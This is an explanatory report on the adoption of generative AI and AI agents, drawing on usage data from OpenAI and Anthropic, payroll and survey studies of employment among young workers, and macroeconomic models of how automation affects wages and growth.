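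### Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared how fast generative AI, the internet and personal computers spread, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers about 20% after three. Much of AI's lead came from use at home. At work, it had spread about as fast as the personal computer.

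By the loosest measure, which counts any use at work, generative AI has since spread faster than computers did. About a quarter of US workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and the share didn't reach half until the late 1990s. Generative AI reached 41% of workers in three years. But people who reported using a computer at work in the 1984 government survey probably used it regularly, whereas the 41% includes people who tried a chatbot once or twice. If the 12% of workers who used AI daily is the fairer comparison, AI was behind computers at the three-year mark.

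AI was also easier to start using than computers were. An employer in 1984 had to buy a machine that cost thousands of dollars, while an employee today can open a chatbot on a computer the firm already owns. Fast early adoption is therefore weaker evidence of commitment for AI than it was for computers.

### Who delegates work to agents

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports what share of people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. By June 2026 the share was under 1% for personal accounts, 17.3% for business accounts, and almost 100% for OpenAI's own staff.

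According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the share for business accounts was barely above zero in August 2025. But the calculation included only existing OpenAI users, so it does not measure adoption among people in general. Not all Codex use is delegation, either. About 40% of requests to Codex involved no outside tool, while 22% of requests to ChatGPT involved one.

To avoid reading people's messages themselves, the researchers had GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data, so the results don't cover businesses.

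| Longest request a user made in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over one hour of human work | 35.4% of users | 70.2% of users |
| Over eight hours of human work | 2.1% of users | 25.6% of users |

In May, 80.6% of users made at least one request of more than 30 minutes.

These figures count users, not requests, so day-long jobs may be rare even though a quarter of users tried one. Someone who makes 100 requests a month has a 26% chance of making at least one day-long request if only 0.3% of requests are that long. Some of the increase could also come from people making more requests.

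The estimates of length are uncertain too. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people, so it can tell easy problems from hard ones. But because these puzzles are short and self-contained, the test provides little support for an estimate that a vague business request would take a person nine hours.

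Use of AI agents is growing fastest outside engineering, from a very low base. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through business accounts rose 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. In another post, it says knowledge workers make up about 20% of Codex users. Between February and the summer, weekly users increased 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Yet in June, Codex generated only 1.9% of output tokens for the average legal user with a business account, and ChatGPT generated the rest.

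A minority of workers does most of the delegating to AI agents. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex accounted for an average of 27% of each person's tokens but 88% of the group's total, because those who used it used it so heavily. Two-thirds of Codex users with business accounts never ran several agents at once in the week Johnston and colleagues examined, compared with 11% of users at OpenAI.

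OpenAI's experience suggests that a department can switch to agents quickly once other obstacles are gone. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens was close to zero in January and about 20% in early April, then rose to 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff had unlimited use. Even so, the median employee had agents running for only 2.5 hours on the day measured, while the most active 1% ran many agents at once, for a combined total of about 71 hours.

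### The gap between leading and typical firms

Each month OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), up from 2.6 times in January. The June ratio was largest in information and technology, at 11.7, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

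The leading firms had access to the same models as other firms, but they more often gave agents reusable instructions, called skills, and connections to company data and software, called plugins. In a typical week, 19% of active users at leading firms used skills and 21% used plugins, compared with 3% and 9% at typical firms. This fits the argument that a lack of preparation holds firms back more than a lack of access does, though it doesn't show that the skills and plugins caused the heavier use.

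A small group of staff using agents could account for the ratio of 8.3, because agents generate far more text than chatbots. If an agent user generates 50 times as many tokens as a chatbot user, a firm where 15% of users run agents and the rest use chatbots would average 8.35 times as many tokens per user as a firm where everybody uses chatbots. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that leading firms get eight times as much done.

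Token counts also don't measure whether the work succeeded, what it was worth or whether anyone used it. An agent stuck on a bug all afternoon may produce more tokens than one that fixes it in a minute. OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be very valuable and a long one may add little.

OpenAI benefits commercially from the conclusion that successful firms use more AI. All six researchers on the Codex study worked for the company, two of them as paid contractors, and an OpenAI model estimated the length of tasks. The Next Web says that no independent party has verified the figures, and that nearly universal use inside the company that sells the product differs from ordinary demand. The counts of accounts and tokens are probably accurate, since OpenAI needs them to run its business. The estimates of task length and the claims about what tokens represent deserve more doubt.

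### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Anthropic's data also show that people delegate more when they use an agent. In the June edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) compared its coding agent, Claude Code, with its chat and office products. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Across all sessions, Claude Code's freedom to make decisions was 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work.

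People still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

Heavy use of agents makes people's attention scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

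Anthropic also sells agents, so its data don't provide an independent check on OpenAI's claims. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic still collected the data. Outsiders can also use public data sets such as SWE-chat, which contains real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Johnston and colleagues cite its findings that users often had to correct the agents and that real use frequently differed from benchmark tests. Open-source developers are a narrow group, and nobody has yet published a representative count of how many workers in any country delegate long tasks to agents.

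### How far firms have integrated AI

Bonney and colleagues estimate that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. Since 18% of US firms had adopted AI, only about 8% of all US firms used it in four or more functions. Using AI in four functions is still a generous measure of integration, because a firm can use chatbots in four departments without changing how any of them works.

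Employees sometimes start using AI before their employer does. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. A firm can learn from such use what AI is good for, but an employee acting alone can't give an agent access to the billing system or change who approves an invoice.

Firms' spending also suggests that AI adoption is "widespread but shallow", as Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues put it in *AI, productivity, and work*. Subscriptions, services and training account for 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at those with more than 500 employees. The rest includes the hardware and internal software development that deeper changes often require.

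In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80% of organisations reported measurable economic returns from agents, but the survey was of over 500 technical leaders, many of whom had probably chosen or built the agents they were judging.

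Interviews give a better idea of what integration involves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, which may have skewed the answers. But factory owners learned a similar lesson about electric motors, which were most useful once factories were reorganised around them.

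## What has AI done to jobs, pay and productivity so far?

There is no sign so far of widespread job losses from AI in the United States, which is unsurprising because most firms still use it in only a few functions. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, though employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The clearest change is that employers now hire people in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI can help with, such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of this change is due to AI.

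### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records up to September 2025 and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The comparison was made within firms, so a bank's job cuts would count only to the extent that they fell more heavily on exposed jobs than on others.

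The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. The paper's new headline figure is that this age group's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

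The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap grew from one to the other. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simpler comparison because it requires no modelling choices. Their within-firm estimates still point the same way, but changed more when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations.

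Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Growth has since slowed. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the same data, shows that employment rose 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed over the year to July 2026.

Firms employed fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and this rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

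The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether people have it do a task for them or help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used it for help. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, since high interest rates would not obviously produce such a pattern. One possible reason for the fall among young workers is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, and beginners have little tacit knowledge.

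### Other possible causes

The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet consider rising interest rates the most plausible explanation for the decline in entry-level jobs, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, so ChatGPT came out while borrowing was quickly becoming more expensive. When business slows, companies stop hiring and fewer people quit, which hurts newcomers to the job market most.

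Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
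| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, so it may miss how high rates affected office hiring.

Education matters much more. College graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are few unexposed graduate jobs to use for comparison. The gap is nine points after adjusting for education and 18 without that adjustment, and the data can't show which estimate is better. Nine is better if something unrelated to AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment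 removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is better.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, and earlier over-hiring does not easily explain that part.

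The early timing makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap began to open in 2023, but in September of that year fewer than 4% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Some employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, and some staff were using chatbots on their own initiative, but it is doubtful that either could have had a large effect so soon. Timing also complicates a study of government records by Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have begun earlier.

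ADP's customers also differ from the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence for a gap is therefore good for typical white-collar industries but weak for the whole economy.

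### New graduates in the summer of 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and young people without a degree.

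Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in any of these comparisons. Official unemployment counts only people who have recently looked for work, so they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase in 2026.

The study's main weakness is its small sample of graduates. If it surveys 2,000 of them over a summer and 8% are unemployed, the margin of error is about 1.2 points for that summer and 1.7 for the difference between two summers. Unemployment could then rise from 8% to 9.5% without the change being statistically significant. The baseline could also hide a gradual effect, since the earlier summers already include some of the damage if AI has been reducing hiring since 2023. Finally, the survey counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café as employed,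 while the payroll data record one fewer young programmer.

Still, a large jump in graduate unemployment, which several executives had predicted, would have been visible. Fairlie and Wu's results are stronger evidence against the most alarming claims about the class of 2026 than against a slow decline in entry-level hiring.

Longer comparisons do show a weaker job market for graduates. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, which suggests a cause broader than AI. Remote work is another possible cause, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in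 occupations with more remote work, and The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considers remote work a driving force.

The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

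The payroll study and a result like Yale's can both be correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022, so the affected group is less than 6% of all workers. If employment in that group is about a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been, total employment is at most 1.2% lower, even if none of those people found other work. A comparison that pools workers of all ages could easily miss a difference that small.

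### Longer searches without more layoffs

Unemployment can rise without an increase in job losses if unemployed people take longer to find work. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of the unemployed find one. Unemployment settles at 1/(1 + 25), or 3.8%. If only 20% find work each month, it settles at 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were not losing or leaving jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. The comparison has the same weakness as the payroll study, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI.

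In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) separated people who are almost always employed from people who lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of the unemployed who found work each month fell by 13 percentage points in the first group and by two in the second. The gap was smaller in the Great Recession, when the falls were 19 and 10 points. Since 2023, job finding has fallen most in occupations highly exposed to AI.

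But there are too few of these workers to explain most of the slowdown. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that people with steady careers in highly exposed jobs account for at most a third of the fall since mid-2023, while less exposed workers account for about half. So even if AI caused the whole decline among exposed workers with steady careers, something else must also be making it harder to find a job. The calculation depends on a measure of exposure that Michael Webb drew up in 2019 from AI patents, before chatbots were in general use.

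They found that job finding fell only modestly among new entrants to the labour force. This is compatible with the payroll study, because their figures cover people who are already unemployed, and many graduates go straight from college to a job. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, attribute the lower employment of young workers mainly to fewer people making that direct move. The Dallas Fed, where both work, reports that among young people entering the most exposed occupations, the share who find work in their first month has fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023. Atkinson and Yamco estimate only a slight effect on total unemployment.

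Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, cite suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. The evidence comes from Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, whose *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) follows AI-related job loss through claims for unemployment insurance. The result may not hold elsewhere, because California has an unusual concentration of technology firms, many of which hired heavily during the pandemic.

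### Missing jobs and what employers report

The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. They calculate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

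The estimate of missing jobs depends on the trend assumed for employment without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall is about 1.1 million jobs smaller. An ageing workforce might account for some of the slower growth. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

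Two of their other figures don't depend on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole. Both figures fit a slowdown in hiring for office work better than a general slump, though they don't prove that AI is responsible.

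According to TechForge (2026), more than 90% of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not changed headcount at their firm over the past three years. The executives had to judge what would have happened without AI, which is difficult even for someone who knows the firm well. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentage much.

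A firm can also reduce its young staff sharply without its chief executive noticing an AI effect. Suppose a company has 200 employees, ten of whom are in their early twenties and work in exposed jobs. Two of the ten leave, and their managers don't replace them because the team can cope with the help of a chatbot. The company now has 20% fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but its total headcount is down by only 1%, well within ordinary variation, so an executive could truthfully report no measurable effect. If many companies do the same, graduates will find it harder to get their first job.

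Firms often cut hiring before they cut staff, because leaving a vacancy unfilled avoids severance pay and damage to morale. The executives in the survey expect to do this. On average they plan for AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years, and in the UK they expect about two-thirds of the reduction to come from slower hiring. American executives expect a 1.2% reduction, while American employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

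The Brookings Institution's review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims about harm to particular groups of workers premature. That is fair as a judgment about causes, but the fall in employment among young workers at ADP's customers is large, has lasted more than three years and extends well beyond software, so it needs an explanation, even if the cause turns out not to be AI.

### Pay

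So far, pay has changed much less than hiring in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries grew at similar rates across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so hiring would probably adjust first. Among people who stayed in the same job, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but it did so at all ages. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up much of the pay in some highly exposed jobs, so pay may have changed in ways the study can't detect.

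The investment firm Apollo reached the opposite conclusion. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on data about how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

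The details make AI a less convincing explanation. Service workers had the largest decline, at 24.3%, while top earners had no significant decline, even though highly paid office workers are among the heaviest users of AI. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, so a return to normal could look like an effect of AI in a comparison that starts in 2023. Apollo's data end in 2025 and cover whole occupations, so they are also poorly suited to detecting a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties.

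### Productivity and the labour share

AI can make some workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13% fewer staff, even though the assistant might make beginners more attractive to hire.

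Gains of this kind are hard to find in national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is about the average since the late 1940s and better than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but at the low end of the range for the past two years.

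AI could account for a good part of that 2.1% or almost none of it. About 8% of employees have become daily users in little more than a year. If each of them gets 10% more done in an hour, output per hour across the economy rises by 0.8%, but with a 2% gain each, it rises by less than 0.2%.

A firm that hires fewer beginners raises its average output per hour even if nobody works any faster, because beginners usually produce less. The productivity J-curve lowers measured output per hour at first.

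The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers in wages and benefits, is at a record low. International Business Times reported in December that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

AI may be helping to lower the labour share without replacing many workers. Suppose national income is $100, of which employees receive $50.50. If AI brings chipmakers and data-centre owners another $1.80 and wages don't change, the labour share falls from 50.5% to 49.6%. Gross domestic income also includes the depreciation of equipment, which rises when companies buy large numbers of chips that soon become obsolete. The labour share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, for reasons that economists still dispute.

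### Agents or AI in general?

None of these effects can yet be tied to AI agents in particular. The payroll study measures which tasks a language model could speed up, and the household surveys don't record whether someone's employer uses AI. ADP removes firm names from the data it shares, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check whether the firms hiring fewer young people are the ones that bought AI. They found that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell fastest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways.

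Most of the gap for young workers opened before many firms had agents. It had already reached 15% in July 2025, and OpenAI's business customers had barely started using Codex in August 2025. The gap widened more slowly once agents began to spread, growing by slightly over a third of a percentage point a month from July 2025 to June 2026, compared with almost half a point a month from November 2022 to July 2025. If AI caused the earlier growth, it did so mostly through chatbots and simple coding assistants, or because employers expected more from the technology.

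Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would be more direct, but it could easily mislead. Agents would appear to create jobs if a fast-growing software company adopted them while it was hiring, and to destroy jobs if a struggling company bought them because it already planned to cut staff. A firm with agents might also take customers from one without them, so the job losses would appear at the firm that never used agents.

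The latest payroll data also end too early to show much about today's agents. The first model with a measured time horizon of about 12 hours came out in February 2026, four months before the data end. A firm that adopted it immediately would have had little time to redesign a department, let alone change how many graduates it recruits for the autumn.

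## What would fast automation do to employment, wages and growth?

Payroll data can't yet show what AI agents will do to jobs, so economists use models to look ahead. Most of these models treat the economy as a list of tasks. People do some, machines do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Even among economists who take this approach, estimates of what AI could add to growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to well over ten points.

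### How automation can raise or lower wages

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining work, which pulls wages down. But production gets cheaper, so customers buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Automation may also create new tasks, such as checking the machine's output. Wages depend on the balance of these effects.

Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it to workers, and automation then lowers the labour share from 60% to 54%. Total wages fall to $56.70 if output rises by 5%, but rise to $62.10 if output rises by 15%. They stay the same if output rises by about 11%. A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore worse for total wages than one that is far cheaper, because it displaces as many people but adds little output.

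Wages can rise while the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But in their model, further automation lowers wages once the share drops below that level, so the finding does not imply that wages would rise in an economy where machines can do almost everything.

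In the past, many displaced workers found work doing new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why this might stop. They break jobs into very small pieces, such as reading a text or judging whether it meets a goal, and argue that new occupations only recombine these pieces. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job made up entirely of pieces that people had been doing for years. If AI can do all the pieces, it can do a new job as soon as somebody invents it.

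### The low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He used the standard result that when some tasks get cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving.

To estimate the share of tasks affected, Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks. A study of computer vision had found that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of the tasks it could do, and 23% of 20% is 4.6%. To estimate the saving on those tasks, Acemoglu used experiments with early AI tools, which suggested that the tools cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so this is a saving of about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.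 Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The inputs describe chatbots and simple tools. Long-horizon agents could change all of them, as the illustrative rows below show.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| All the exposed tasks become worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
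| Agents can also do twice as many tasks | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Agents also save 80% of labour costs, not 27% | 40% | 43% | 17% |

The last row amounts to about 1.6% a year, which would nearly double recent US productivity growth. Smaller changes to Acemoglu's assumptions also matter. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

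The multiplication works well only for small changes, because it holds each task's share of the economy fixed. When a task becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further price cuts have less effect.

### What one human task can hold back

In a hypothetical billing office, ten employees each do one of the ten steps that every invoice needs, and together they send 100 invoices a day. Agents then take over the nine steps other than approval and do them instantly. If the nine employees who did those steps leave, the office still sends 100 invoices a day, because the remaining employee can't approve them any faster. If the nine learn to approve invoices instead, the office can send 1,000 a day, but better agents can't raise that number any further.

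Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call such steps weak links. In their model the tasks are less rigid than in the billing office, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero in the billing office. If it were one or more, unlimited progress at a single task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP grows by a factor of

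(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and automation that made all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18%, by one estimate (the formula behind the estimate gives closer to 19%).

That number is very sensitive to σ, which economists can't measure precisely. GDP rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75.

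The calculation also assumes that everyone who did the cognitive work stays idle. Extending the formula shows how much this assumption affects pay. The extension assumes that office work, manual work and machines each account for a third of GDP, that AI does all the office work for almost nothing, and that people and machines can't take over each other's remaining tasks. "Average pay" below is total wages divided by all workers, including those without a job.

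| What happens next | GDP | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers stay idle | +19% | −11% |
| All of them move to manual work | +48% | −63% |
| They move, and the stock of machines doubles | +138% | +78% |

In the first case, manual workers are scarce and their pay rises by 78%, while office workers earn nothing. In the second, the former office workers compete for the same manual jobs and everybody's pay collapses, although the country is much richer. In the third, there are enough vehicles, tools and buildings for the extra workers, so pay rises sharply instead of collapsing. The example is crude because it assumes that accountants can become competent electricians overnight, but it shows why the effect of automation on wages depends so much on whether investment keeps up.

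Jones and Tonetti also model the long run. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a patient with dementia, infinite productivity at the other 95% makes output about 3.6 times as large. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which is half a percent a year in the model.

Their simulations of the path there differ greatly. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks stay human. (Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real.)

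Neither simulation uses evidence about agents. Both depend on estimates of how many tasks past technologies automated. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. In the slow case, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimates were double the true figures, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points.

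Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after most weak links have been removed, but breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help somebody hack the financial system.

### When machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks every year. Their results depend mainly on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit. Machines eventually reach that limit if it exists, but otherwise some work is always left for people.

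The simulations cover four cases. If automation is slow and never complete, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, much as in the past century. If automation is complete in 20 years, wages rise a little at first but collapse before then, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

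With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages collapse to about 36% of their starting level. If automation is complete, they stay there however fast output grows, because an extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale reaches a less gloomy conclusion about similar conditions. He assumes that AI can do all work but needs computing power to do it. No firm will pay a person more than the computing power for the same work would cost, which caps wages. Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

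Yet in his model workers as a group never earn less than they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Employers outside the zone would have to match those wages.

Restrepo's guarantee depends on what workers need besides their own skill. In his economy before AI, labour is the only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also need capital, whose owners can earn roughly three times as much after full automation as before. A zone without AI would have to pay that higher price for its machines and buildings, leaving less for wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other scarce resources limit output, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Almost all work needs equipment, energy or space, so his guarantee gives workers limited protection in practice.

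The highest growth figures come from Epoch AI. In its *GATE* model (2025), investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It then adds several factors that slow growth, including uncertain investors and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

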